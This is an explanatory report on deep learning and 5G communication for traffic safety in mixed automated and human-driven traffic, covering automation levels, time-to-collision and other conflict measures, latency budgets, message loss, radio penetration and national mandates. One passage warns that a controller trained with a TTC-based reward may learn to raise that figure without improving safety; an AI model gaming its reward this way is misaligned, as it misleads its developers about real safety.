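# Deep learning for traffic safety where automated and human-driven vehicles share 5G-connected roads

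## Mixed traffic, connected vehicles and collision risk

In mixed traffic, automated and human-driven vehicles use the same lanes and junctions. An automated vehicle is one whose software does all the driving within stated conditions. Such vehicles already carry passengers in several American cities, where people drive nearly all the other cars. In *Deep Learning-Based Traffic Safety Solution*, a study of lane changes, Yu and colleagues (2021) expected the mixture to persist for many decades.

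The safety problem comes from uneven information. Two automated vehicles can exchange positions and plans by radio. A human driver about to change lanes may signal late or not at all, and the driver's car usually transmits nothing and takes no commands. Engineers therefore use deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, to predict what such drivers will do and choose a response. 5G, the fifth generation of mobile-phone networks, carries data between the vehicles and roadside equipment that can transmit. Success can mean accurate predictions of lane changes, a simulator run without collisions, or fewer crashes per kilometre on public roads. Only road data can show that crashes have fallen, and much of the research has not reached that stage.

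### Automation and connection

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a typical driver could go), according to which jobs remain with a person. At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed together, but the driver watches the road and must step in whenever necessary. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online gloss on the standard, summarizes the rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". At Level 3 the software does the whole driving task within the conditions it is designed for, and the person may stop supervising but must take over on request. At Level 4 the person no longer has to take over. If something fails or those conditions no longer hold, the software itself brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition",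 for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States classifies Waymo's robotaxis as Level 4, and General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise as Level 2, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of its research. It describes Level 3 vehicles as very rare and says that Level 5 vehicles do not yet exist.

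An automation level means little without its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is designed for. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder task. The level also doesn't measure safety. The manufacturer assigns it based on the design intent, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it. Regulators can also restrict where a system may drive without changing its level. Walford (2026) reported in *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state from 11 November 2026, after some of them drove into an active construction closure.

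Connection is a separate matter. A connected vehicle, automated or not, exchanges data with other vehicles, roadside equipment or a network; the general name for such links is vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) describes several depths of cooperation. Vehicles may share their state, such as position. They may share intent, such as a planned path, or seek agreement on a joint plan, such as a coordinated merge. The document adds that nothing in it implies that automation needs this cooperation in order to be safe. So all four combinations are possible:

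| | Connected | Not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | A Waymo robotaxi with a data link to the company's remote assistance staff | A driverless shuttle that follows a fixed route using only its own sensors and a stored map |
| Human-driven | A car whose driver receives a radio warning that a vehicle ahead has braked hard | An older car with no data link |

The table does not show who is at the other end of a vehicle's connection. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and approximately 70 assistance agents on duty at any given time in February 2026, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. The agents do not drive. They supply context, often by answering multiple-choice questions, and the car's software can reject their suggestions, according to a company statement quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using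 human intervention*. This link may help at a confusing road closure, but it carries no messages from an unconnected car in the next lane.

Direct warnings between vehicles work only if both vehicles have compatible radios. If 30 per cent of vehicles have them (a penetration rate of 30 per cent) and traffic mixes at random, only 9 per cent of vehicle pairs (0.3 × 0.3) can exchange messages. Early deployment therefore brings less benefit than the penetration rate suggests, unless roadside sensors can supply the missing information about vehicles without radios.

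### One merge, from sensing to control

In a hypothetical case, an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the motorway lane nearest a ramp. A human driver slightly ahead in the next lane is about to cut in. A second automated car is coming down the ramp and needs a gap in the first car's lane. The two automated cars have compatible radios, but the human driver's car has none.

The first step is sensing, using lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and cameras pick out traffic lights and construction zones. Radar measures distance and speed and remains effective in rain, fog and snow, according to Waymo's description of its sensors. Software detects vehicles in the sensor data and tracks them by joining the detections into paths with a position, speed and heading at each moment. Tracking often relies on a Kalman filter, which combines a vehicle's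 predicted position with a new, noisy measurement. This lets the software keep tracking a vehicle that the sensors briefly lose. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, a review of 56 sources, warn that a system can score well on standard detection benchmarks and still produce tracks that break up when two road users are negotiating priority. A benchmark score averages over many easy moments, so it can be high even if tracking fails in the few hard moments that matter in a merge.

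Communication gives the motorway car information that its sensors cannot, because the ramp car sends its position, speed and planned path, perhaps before it comes into view. To use that message, the motorway car's software needs a time stamp and a shared coordinate system. It must also match the message to its own sensor track, or it may treat one vehicle as two. Delay matters too, since the motorway car travels 3 m in a tenth of a second. Roadside equipment could also direct the merge, and SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) sets out such a concept for automated vehicles. However, the concept coordinates only the merging automated vehicles, so it does not cover the human driver in the next lane.

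Prediction uses the tracks and messages to estimate where everyone will be over the next few seconds. The ramp car has declared a plan, which may change, but the human driver's behaviour is the only guide to what that driver will do. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) notes that an automated vehicle has no direct access to other road users' intentions, so its software must infer them from motion, context and traffic rules. Intention prediction turns those cues into a probability for each manoeuvre, for example 70 per cent that the driver stays in lane and 30 per cent that the driver cuts in. It needs an unbroken track. If a lorry hides the car for long enough to break the track, the evidence of a slow drift towards the lane line may be lost.

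The decision step has to weigh these possibilities. Easing off would open a gap for the ramp car, but the human driver may also be tempted to take it. Because the forecast depends on what the motorway car does, a single fixed forecast is not enough. The software needs to compare what others would probably do if the motorway car slowed, held its speed or changed lanes.

Control turns the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration, and the whole chain then repeats many times a second. Control needs a path that the tyres and brakes can follow and a current estimate of the car's motion. Salah and colleagues argue that state prediction and safety margins should include the delays from perception, communication and computing. They also caution that a track can look smooth because the filter waited for later measurements, and that this delay makes the track less useful for immediate braking.

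### Where the learning happens

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which are arranged in layers and set by training. It takes in numbers, such as pixel values or a vehicle's recent positions, and outputs other numbers, such as the probability of a lane change.

In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error between its output and that answer. Sensing uses this method, often with images or laser scans in which people have marked the vehicles. Prediction uses it too, but requires almost no manual labeling, because a recording of traffic already shows what each driver did three seconds later.

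Supervised learning can also train the decision step. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the examples are pairs of a situation *s* and the action *a* that an expert driver took. Rahmani and colleagues give the quantity that training minimises:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Here *N* is the number of examples, π is the policy (the learned rule from observation to action), θ is the policy's weights, and ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. For a steering angle, ℓ is typically the squared difference. A small average error is encouraging, but it covers only situations that the expert reached. Once the policy drives, each small mistake changes what the car meets next, and the car may drift into situations that the recordings don't include. Researchers therefore distinguish open-loop operation,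 in which the policy produces one fixed path from a starting observation, from closed-loop operation, in which it receives new observations at every step and responds to them.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy without examples of correct actions. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward, such as a small gain for progress or a large penalty for a collision. Over many attempts, training shifts the policy towards actions that earn more in total. This suits the decision step, because a merge is a series of choices whose consequences arrive later. Its weak points are the reward and the simulator. Rahmani and colleagues observe that popular simulators typically move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded paths. A replayed vehicle will not brake for the learner or take advantage of a gap it opens, so a policy can train for a very long time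 without practising the negotiation that makes merging difficult.

Some steps don't need machine learning. Communication runs mainly on engineered protocols, and a Kalman filter is a standard statistical method. For control, engineers often use model predictive control, which calculates a short sequence of actions within set limits, carries out the first part, then repeats the process.

### Measuring how close traffic comes to a crash

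Crash counts are a poor measure of danger in a new system. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) explains that crashes are rare and random, and that reports contain little about the behaviour that led to them. IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes in the United States go unreported. A junction with a bad blind spot can have close calls for years before its crash count stands out. Researchers therefore study close calls, using surrogate safety measures. They define a conflict as an encounter that approaches a collision under some model of how the road users will move, and a near miss as a conflict severe enough to deserve review.

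Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and path. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at signalled junctions, traces the measure to Hayward's work in 1972. For a follower and a leader in one lane,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{g}{v_F - v_L}, \qquad v_F > v_L$$

where *g* is the gap between the bumpers and the two speeds belong to the follower and the leader. A 30 m gap that closes at 6 m/s gives 30 / 6 = 5 s.

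Time headway is the time between the leader and the follower passing the same point on the road, measured front bumper to front bumper. If the leader has length *l* and the follower holds its speed,

$$h = \frac{g + l}{v_F}$$

With the same 30 m gap, a 4.5 m long leader and a follower travelling at 30 m/s, the headway is 34.5 / 30 = 1.15 s. Headway does not depend on whether the gap is closing. It indicates how much margin the follower has to respond to an unexpected event.

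Post-encroachment time (PET) suits paths that cross. It is the interval between one road user leaving the shared area and the other entering it:

$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{second enters}} - t_{\text{first leaves}}$$

If a turning car clears the area where its path crosses that of an oncoming car at 12.0 s, and the oncoming car enters it at 13.2 s, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.2 s. For a vehicle approaching at steady speed, PET can also be calculated as its distance from the crossing point when the first road user leaves, divided by its speed. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) calculated PET this way for pedestrians who crossed in front of an automated vehicle on a fixed track. A pedestrian who stopped short of the track had no PET, but time to collision (TTC) could still describe the approach.

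The choice of measure depends on the geometry of the conflict. *PRISA* (2026), which uses roadside lidar to assess junctions, describes the US Federal Highway Administration's method as using time-to-collision (TTC) for rear-end conflicts and post-encroachment time (PET) for crossing conflicts. It also reports that later studies found a significant correlation between simulated conflicts and field crash data at signalled junctions. Software can compute TTC as a situation unfolds and brake in response. An observed PET is available only after the second road user has entered the conflict area, which is too late to warn of that encounter, so Salah and colleagues assign it to monitoring. A PET predicted from forecast paths can give a warning, but its accuracy depends on the forecast.

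### When the measures mislead

TTC is calculated as if neither vehicle will change speed, so the same value can precede very different outcomes. In the 5 s example, the follower travels at 30 m/s and the leader at 24 m/s. If the leader holds its speed, the follower can avoid a collision by slowing at a steady 6² / (2 × 30) = 0.6 m/s², which is very gentle braking. If the leader instead brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard after a one-second reaction time, the cars collide 2.75 s after the leader starts to brake, at a closing speed of 12 m/s. With a reaction time of half a second, they still collide, at 9 m/s.

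The braking rates and one-second reaction time in this example match the central settings in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026), which examines what would happen if the leader braked at each moment of ordinary car-following. The data came from aerial recordings of an expressway in Nanjing and comprised 745,540 frames in which one vehicle followed another. In 51 per cent of them the follower was no faster than the leader, so TTC had no finite value and a conventional analysis would have classed them as safe, even though some of those followers were accelerating towards the leader. Among frames that counted as safe at a TTC threshold of 1.5 s, 14.3 per cent would have ended in a collision under the assumed braking. The results show how much of ordinary driving TTC leaves out, although the 14.3 per cent figure measures exposure to a hypothetical event at a single site,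 and leaders seldom brake that hard.

A time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 s is a common threshold for a serious conflict, but *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) finds no consensus on where danger begins between 1.0 and 2.5 s, and notes that many events below 1.5 s end safely. It concludes that such measures can reliably rank severity but not estimate absolute risk. *HERMES* cites work from 2024 in which TTC performed worse when predicting more than about two seconds ahead. Research reviewed by Salah and colleagues found that, even for critical values below 1.5 s, single-lane TTC could differ by roughly 20 per cent from a two-dimensional version, which predicts when the outlines of the two vehicles will overlap.

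Extreme value theory can be used to estimate crash probability from close calls, by fitting a curve to the most severe conflicts and extending it to the point of collision. The estimate still depends on how conflict severity is measured and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the observed data. If a trained controller halves the number of events with a low time-to-collision (TTC), that is a useful result, but it doesn't show that crashes would also halve. This is particularly true if the training reward included TTC and the policy learned to raise it in ways that do little for safety.

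### The main conflicts

Five kinds of conflict account for most of what follows.

- Cut-ins occur when a driver moves from a neighbouring lane into the gap ahead. A car that enters 10 m in front and travels 2 m/s faster has no finite TTC, yet at 30 m/s the follower's headway has just fallen to about half a second. Early prediction buys the most here, because gentle braking can begin before the car crosses the line.
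- Merging brings two streams into one lane, with the end of the ramp as a deadline. Drivers often accelerate to claim a gap and then slow to match the traffic, according to research that Laughter reviews, so a snapshot of speed can give the wrong impression. Two connected vehicles can agree on an order. With a human driver between them, the agreement may fail.
- Rear-end conflicts arise when a follower closes on a slower or braking leader. TTC and headway fit them well, and a modified TTC that includes acceleration copes better with stop-and-go traffic. An automated car can control its distance to the vehicle ahead; it has much less influence over the person following behind.
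- Hidden crossing vehicles emerge from behind a building, a parked lorry or a queue. The car's own sensors have no track of them, so there is nothing from which to calculate TTC. A message from the hidden vehicle would help, as would a roadside sensor with a view of both roads. Filters that carry a track through a blocked view only help if some sensor has already detected the vehicle.
- Unprotected turns cross oncoming traffic that has the right of way, without a signal phase that stops it. The turning vehicle's software must judge whether the gap is long enough, and that depends on whether the oncoming driver will hold speed, brake or accelerate to get through. Gap time, the predicted separation between the two vehicles, can inform the choice before the turn begins; PET records how much margin was left.

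## Choosing a 5G link and setting its delay budget

The ramp car can send its merging plan to the motorway car by three routes: directly by radio, through a base station and a computer close to the road, or over the internet to a distant data centre and back. The route determines how old the message is on arrival, which vehicles can receive it, and whether the cars can still communicate when the phone network has no signal.

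### Three routes for a message

Sidelink is direct radio between nearby devices. It suits warnings that are useful for only a fraction of a second, such as hard braking two cars ahead, and negotiation between neighbouring automated cars over a gap. It also works where there is no network. ETSI's *Service requirements for enhanced V2X scenarios* (2026) is the European edition of a specification from 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-phone standards. It requires support for direct messages between vehicles not served by a 4G or 5G network. Sidelink's main limits are its range and the need for the other device to have a compatible radio.

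A route through a base station reaches further than the sidelink. The car sends its message to the network, a server forwards or processes it, and the network sends the result to other cars. In edge computing, the operator keeps that server inside its own network, close to the road. The base station route suits tasks that need a wider view than one car has, such as ordering merging vehicles, passing on what roadside cameras detect, or warning of a queue beyond sidelink range. When coverage fails, this route stops working and the car relies on its own sensors and its sidelink.

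A distant cloud has more computing power, but its delay is longer and less predictable. It suits map updates, reports of road closures and retraining models on fleet data. It can also handle requests for remote advice if the car can wait safely for the answer, but no emergency manoeuvre should depend on the cloud. Without coverage, the car can keep using its stored map, which gradually goes out of date.

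Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2023), in *Direct-V2X Support with 5G Network-based Communications*, calculated how long a message takes to travel from one car to another through a 5G network. They added up six delays:

$$l = l_{\text{radio}} + l_{\text{transport}} + l_{\text{core}} + l_{\text{internet}} + l_{\text{server}} + l_{\text{peering}}$$

The delay terms cover the radio uplink and downlink, the operator's transport network, its core network, any internet connection to the server, the server's processing, and any connection between two operators. The figures below are in milliseconds, for a three-lane motorway under the lightest load. Nine in ten messages arrive within the 90th percentile delay, and all but one in 10,000 arrive within the 99.99th.

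| Server and operators | Average | 90th percentile | 99.99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge server, one operator | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Central cloud, one operator | 16.7 | 28.0 | 50.8 |
| Edge servers, two operators with a local connection | 4.7 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Edge servers, two operators with a remote connection | 17.4 | 34.8 | 105.0 |

Moving the server from the operator's core network to the base station saves only 2 ms on average. The connection between operators affects delay far more. If two operators exchange traffic only at a remote internet exchange, the slowest messages take more than 100 ms, even with servers at the edge.

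These figures are optimistic because the model reserves network capacity for vehicle messages, uses a server that only forwards them, and assumes that one transmission from the base station can reach many cars. Under 3GPP's Release 17 standards, the network still had to send each car its own copy. At a fairly light load, sending copies to four or more cars pushed the slowest messages past 10 ms. At the heaviest load, the 99.99th-percentile delay for an edge server rose from 5.8 to 32.5 ms because the radio channel filled up. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues therefore propose using the network route alongside sidelink, either as a second path or to relieve a crowded sidelink channel.

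### LTE-V2X and 5G NR-V2X

C-V2X covers two generations of radio: LTE-V2X, which uses 4G technology and dates from 3GPP's Release 14, and NR-V2X, which uses New Radio, the 5G interface. Neither can decode the other's sidelink messages, so a car needs both radios to reach both kinds of vehicle. The LTE-era requirements, as reproduced by itecspec, set a delay limit of 100 ms for messages between two vehicles, or between a vehicle and a roadside unit (fixed equipment that exchanges messages with vehicles). The limit is 20 ms only for pre-crash sensing. According to ETSI, the newer specification covers advanced features that the LTE-era requirements cannot support.

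Much of the equipment on sale is still LTE-V2X. For *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) fitted commercial Release 14 C-V2X radios to three cars and a roadside unit at junctions, motorway ramps and car parks. No country had fully commercialised 5G-V2X by July 2026, according to *지능형 교통체계 혁신 '골든타임'…5G 승부수 삼아야* (정, 2026), a report in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. An industry expert told the newspaper that LTE-V2X has a delay of 60 to 65 ms. *Latency Components in 5G for Edge Application Discovery and Proximity Services* (Rico, 2026) gives a standards target of 3 to 10 ms for sidelink and a measured average of about 25 ms for C-V2X in one set of link tests.

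A car may also combine a 5G modem for the network with an LTE radio for its sidelink, so "5G-connected" on a data sheet does not necessarily mean that the sidelink uses 5G.

### The delay budget

A delay budget adds up all the delays between an event on the road and a vehicle's response to it. The latency in 3GPP's requirements covers only the time from when the source transmits a message to when the receiving application has it, so it leaves out the sensing beforehand and the braking afterwards.

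At 30 m/s, a car covers 3 m in 100 ms and 0.6 m in 20 ms. The budget below uses that speed for a hypothetical case in which a roadside lidar detects a hazard, an edge server generates a warning, and an automated car brakes.

| Stage | Delay (ms) | Travel at 30 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: average wait for the next lidar frame | 50 | 1.5 |
| Encoding: detecting the object and packing the message | 50 | 1.5 |
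| Radio access and network, up to the server | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Computing | 50 | 1.5 |
| Return through the network and radio | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Actuation: build-up of braking force | 150 | 4.5 |
| Total | 317 | 9.5 |

The network figures come from Rico, who splits a measured round trip of 17.3 ms to a nearby server into 7.0 ms for the radio link and 10.3 ms for everything beyond it. The sensing figure is based on an assumed lidar rate of ten scans a second. The encoding, computing and actuation figures are placeholders for a designer to replace with measurements from the actual equipment. With these figures, the 5G link takes up about a twentieth of the budget. Using a regional data centre would increase the network round trip to 42.8 ms, and the vehicle would travel only 0.8 m farther during the delay.

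*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports a median delay of 498 ms for remote driving over commercial 5G, measured over the full loop from camera to operator's screen and from operator's controls to the vehicle's response. The video leg, from camera to screen, took 190 ms. Over 4G, the full loop took 516 ms, 18 ms longer. The 5G service was non-standalone, meaning it still relied on a 4G core network.

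If a message carries a time stamp, the receiver can compensate for delay by projecting the sender's position forward at its last known speed. The remaining position error comes from any change in speed and is ½*at*², where *a* is the sender's acceleration and *t* is the delay. For a car braking at 6 m/s², that error is 3 cm after 100 ms but 3 m after 1 s. Lost reaction time is harder to recover. For every 100 ms that a braking message is delayed, a follower at 30 m/s starts to brake 3 m further down the road.

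### Requirements and field measurements

For advanced driving, ETSI sets these limits on the delay between vehicles:

| Use | Maximum latency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information for automated driving | 100 ms | no figure |
| Cooperative lane change, lower automation | 25 ms | 90% |
| Cooperative lane change, higher automation | 10 ms | 99.99% |
| Cooperative collision avoidance | 10 ms | 99.99% |
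| Emergency alignment of trajectories | 3 ms | 99.999% |

These are design targets for a network, and missing one does not by itself make a manoeuvre dangerous. Such targets can differ widely, even for the same task. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for remote driving, 3GPP asks for 5 ms between vehicle and server, while the 5G Automotive Association, an industry group, allows 100 ms for sensor data sent from the vehicle and 20 ms for commands sent to it. Early expectations of 5G were higher still. In *Autonomous Vehicles in 5G and Beyond*, Hakak, Gadekallu and colleagues (2022) credited it with a latency of 1 ms for everyday users.

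Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CICV5G*, measured message delay on a real 5G network. They drove a car around a test base at Tongji University in China and collected over 300,000 records of messages sent from the car to a cloud server and back. On the urban and arterial-road sections, the average round trip took 17 to 21 ms, and nine in ten messages returned within 25 ms. Since a message to another car would also go up to the server and down again, this just meets the lane-change limit for lower automation. No message met the 10 ms limit for higher automation, as the fastest took 11 ms. The longest delay in each test ranged from 265 ms to 694 ms, in which time a car at 30 m/s would travel 8 to 21 m.

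Choosing a network by its average delay could lead to the wrong choice. On the arterial road, the site's private 5G network averaged a delay of about 20 ms, against 19 ms on the public one. But only 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of messages on the private network took 100 ms or more, compared with 0.9 to 1.3 per cent on the public network. At 1.3 per cent, a car that sends ten messages a second would have a delay that long about every eight seconds.

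Coverage had a much larger effect on delay than driving speed, which made hardly any difference up to 80 km/h. In the rural zone, where the private network's signal was poor, messages from a stationary car took 119 ms on average and 1,568 ms at worst. At 10 km/h the connection sometimes dropped. The public network averaged 17 ms in the same zone.

Long delays also occur at handover, when a device switches from one base station to the next. Fezeu and colleagues measured an average round trip of 36.6 ms between a car in Minneapolis and a nearby cloud server. Handovers raised the delay of the car's sensor frames by up to 85 per cent, and a poor radio channel raised it by about 48 per cent. *TARMM* (2026) reports that in an indoor test, the 99th-percentile round trip was 40 ms for stationary phones and 124 ms for a phone moving between cells. The exact figures won't apply to a motorway, where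 cells are larger and cars cross them at speed.

A designer who models delay as a normal distribution, as some earlier control studies did, will miss such events. In the test that produced the 694 ms delay, the mean was 17 ms and the standard deviation 14 ms, so the worst case was 48 standard deviations above the mean. Zhang and colleagues found that a gamma distribution, which has a longer tail, fit better. But they cleaned the data first, so their fit describes ordinary delay better than rare failures.

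The effect of a long delay depends on when it occurs. The same team had the cloud plan the car's path and added artificial delays. With delays of 500 to 700 ms, the car strayed sideways by no more than 7 cm on straight sections but by up to 65 cm on curves.

### Message age and runs of lost messages

The age of a message is the time since the sender measured the data in it, and it keeps growing until a newer message arrives. If a car sends a message every *T* seconds, each takes *d* seconds to arrive, and *k* in a row go missing, the age of the receiver's newest information reaches

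$$A_{\max} = d + (k+1)\,T$$

With ten messages a second and a delay of 20 ms, information is up to 120 ms old if no messages are lost. After five losses in a row, it can be 620 ms old, and a car at 30 m/s moves 18.6 m in that time. Cutting the radio delay from 20 ms to 10 ms would reduce that distance by only 0.3 m.

*NS3Learn* (2026) cites an analysis that traced message losses on LTE sidelink to four causes: the receiver is transmitting and cannot listen, the signal is too weak to detect, the signal is corrupted on its way through the air, or two messages use the same part of the radio channel at the same time.

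Message collisions tend to come in runs when no base station assigns slots. Each car picks its own slot and keeps it for several messages, a method called semi-persistent scheduling. If two cars pick the same slot, their messages keep colliding until one car picks again. In *A fixed-point model for semi-persistent scheduling of vehicular safety messages* (2018), a collision destroys every message in the reservation period.

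When cars reserve a slot for several messages at a time, calculations that treat each loss as independent underestimate the chance of losing several messages in a row. Suppose one message in ten is lost. If losses were independent, the chance of losing the next five in a row would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Suppose instead that cars keep each slot for ten messages and that one reservation in ten clashes throughout, so all ten of its messages are lost. The average loss is still one in ten, but a run of five that starts at a random message falls wholly inside a clashing reservation with probability 0.1 × 6/10 = 0.06, which is 6,000 times as likely.

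If a main link and a backup each deliver 99 per cent of messages, they together deliver 99.99 per cent only if they fail independently. If a lorry blocks both antennas at once, the backup adds very little.

One way to break up a run of clashes is to have a car occasionally switch slots for a single message. *Study of BSM Inter-Packet Gap Tails in C-V2X Networks* (2023) found in simulation that this substantially shortened the longest gaps between safety messages but slightly reduced the share of messages received. Runs also occur in 5G sidelink, and *Improving One-Shot Transmission in NR Sidelink Resource Allocation for V2X Communication* (2023) reports that in dense traffic this method shortens them but increases the total number of clashes.

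The one-off slot change slightly lowers the packet reception ratio, which is the share of vehicles at a given distance that receive a message. For a braking warning, a more useful measure is the wireless blind spot probability, which *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (2026) also uses. It is the chance that two vehicles receive nothing from each other throughout a chosen time window.

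### Congestion and oversized messages

Messages clash more often as radio traffic on the channel increases. Engineers measure this traffic with the channel busy ratio, the share of the channel's subdivisions in which a radio senses power above a set threshold during a 100 ms window. Position messages are small, but Todisco, Andreani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* that the load can grow significantly when cars also share the objects their sensors detect. They argue that engineers should jointly design the rules for choosing which objects to send and the rules for using the radio.

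In *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data*, Arockiasamy (2026) simulated messages for more than 100,000 real vehicle paths from drone recordings and concluded that synthetic traffic may overestimate congestion.

Richer data is harder to share. Wu and colleagues tested neural networks that exchange intermediate results to combine what several vehicles see. The one that sent the least data needed 59.5 kilobytes per frame to work with a single partner. Sending that took 298 ms over the LTE-generation radios, a rate of about 1.6 megabits per second. ETSI lists data rates from 10 to 1,000 megabits per second for sensor sharing at higher levels of automation.

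Sharing data that arrives late can make detection worse than sharing none. V2VNet, an older method, scored 0.81 on a detection measure that runs from 0 to 1 when it had three partners and an unlimited network. Over the real radios it scored 0.32, below the 0.34 to 0.38 that single cars reached, because the shared data described a scene that had already changed.

Commercial 5G still has limited upload capacity because operators build their networks mainly for downloads. In Minneapolis, Fezeu and colleagues measured average upload rates of 47 to 78 megabits per second across three operators. Four cameras and one 64-beam lidar would need 309 megabits per second. It therefore makes sense to process sensor data in the car or at the roadside and send only short descriptions of the objects found.

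### Why direct cooperation needs many equipped vehicles

If vehicles meet at random and a proportion *p* of them have radios, both vehicles are equipped in *p*² of encounters. This is why a 30 per cent penetration rate let only 9 per cent of vehicle pairs exchange messages in the earlier example. For both vehicles to be equipped in half of all encounters, 71 per cent of vehicles would need radios; for nine in ten encounters, 95 per cent would need them.

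In China, manufacturers delivered 344,000 passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X from January to June 2026, only 4.03 per cent of the new cars in that market. The figures come from an industry research institute, as reported by 范 (2026) in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X*, an article in China's *National Business Daily*. If all the new cars in that market met only one another, both cars would have C-V2X in 0.0403² = 0.16 per cent of encounters, or about one in 600.

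That figure is a share of sales, not of vehicles on the road, where older cars without radios predominate. The random-meeting assumption can cause an error in the opposite direction, because equipped vehicles may cluster in certain cities or fleets. If a roadside unit detects unequipped vehicles, only the car receiving the warning needs a radio, so the share of encounters covered near the unit rises towards *p*.

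Incompatible radios further reduce the share of encounters in which two vehicles can exchange messages. If half of all vehicles have a radio, a quarter of encounters are between two equipped vehicles. If those radios are split evenly between two incompatible types, the share of encounters that allow an exchange falls to 0.25² + 0.25² = 12.5 per cent.

### Deployment and mandates

China had more than 11,000 roadside units in place by early 2026, and 20 cities are running trials that link vehicles, roads and cloud services. Its existing national C-V2X standards are voluntary, and 范 reports that carmakers have been reluctant to pay for a feature that buyers cannot see. In July 2026 the transport ministry published a draft mandatory standard for commercial vehicles. It would require new coaches, lorries and tractor units to leave the factory with terminals for LTE-V2X sidelink, a 4G technology,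 starting 25 months after the standard takes effect. An unnamed industry source told the newspaper that work had begun on a wider requirement. The 2027 edition of China's new-car safety ratings will include six C-V2X tests, up from three.

India has proposed the broadest mandate, which was still a draft when the road transport ministry announced it in August 2026. IANS's *Centre proposes smart safety system for vehicles to prevent collisions* (2026) reports that the draft would amend the country's motor vehicle rules. Any vehicle built from 1 October 2027 with vehicle-to-vehicle communication would have to meet a new standard, AIS-230, and from 1 October 2028 all new two-wheelers, passenger vehicles and commercial vehicles would need such a system. Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory V2V communication systems from October 2028* notes that the
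 mandate depends on the government approving the draft, and 范 still described it as a plan in late October. The technology is C-V2X, according to The Week's *Forget E20, Gadkari now wants cars that talk to each other* (2026).

Even a firm mandate to fit radios in new vehicles would take years to show results. If a country replaced a fifteenth of its vehicles each year, a third would have radios after five years, and about 11 per cent of encounters would be between two equipped vehicles.

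South Korea lost time to a dispute over radio types. It began trials in 2014 and put 50 billion won into a large demonstration in 2019. Then the science ministry backed LTE while the transport ministry backed WAVE, a short-range system related to Wi-Fi. The government settled on LTE after about two years, but by then the demonstration had shrunk, and the full programme never followed. In July 2026, 정 reported that the science ministry was starting to move to 5G-V2X.

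The two newspapers cover the United States and Europe only briefly. The United States has a national deployment plan, according to 范. Europe once supported only WAVE-type short-range radio but now leaves the choice of technology open, and carmakers including BMW and Volkswagen have chosen C-V2X for their next systems. 정 adds that Europe's new-car safety ratings take V2X into account. The ratings encourage manufacturers to fit radios but do not require them to. If manufacturers choose different technologies, their cars could be unable to exchange messages unless they carry both types of radio.

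## Detecting vehicles that do not transmit

In cooperative perception, a roadside unit or another vehicle can detect an older car with no radio, a pedestrian or a cyclist and pass the information to an automated car. One well-placed roadside sensor can report every vehicle in its view.

### A hidden car at a junction

Suppose an automated car approaches a crossroads at 12 m/s. A building hides the side road, where a car with no radio is approaching at 15 m/s, and both cars will reach the crossing point in four seconds. The automated car's sensors will not detect the other car until the crossing point is 15 m away. If its software and brakes take 0.3 s to respond, it has 11.4 m left to stop. That requires braking at 12² / (2 × 11.4) = 6.3 m/s², which is very hard. A lidar on a pole at the corner covers both roads and detects the other car while the automated car is still 48 m from the crossing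 point. With the same 0.3 s delay, braking at 1.6 m/s² is enough.

In *CoInfra*, Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a working roadside system that could supply such a report. They mounted 14 sensor units on light poles at the University of Waterloo in Canada, each with a lidar, two cameras, a small computer and a commercial 5G modem. Ten times a second, each unit scans the road, detects the objects in view and updates their tracks, which takes 52 ms on average. The unit then sends a time-stamped list of objects to a cloud server. A list of one to two kilobytes takes another 24 ms on average to arrive.

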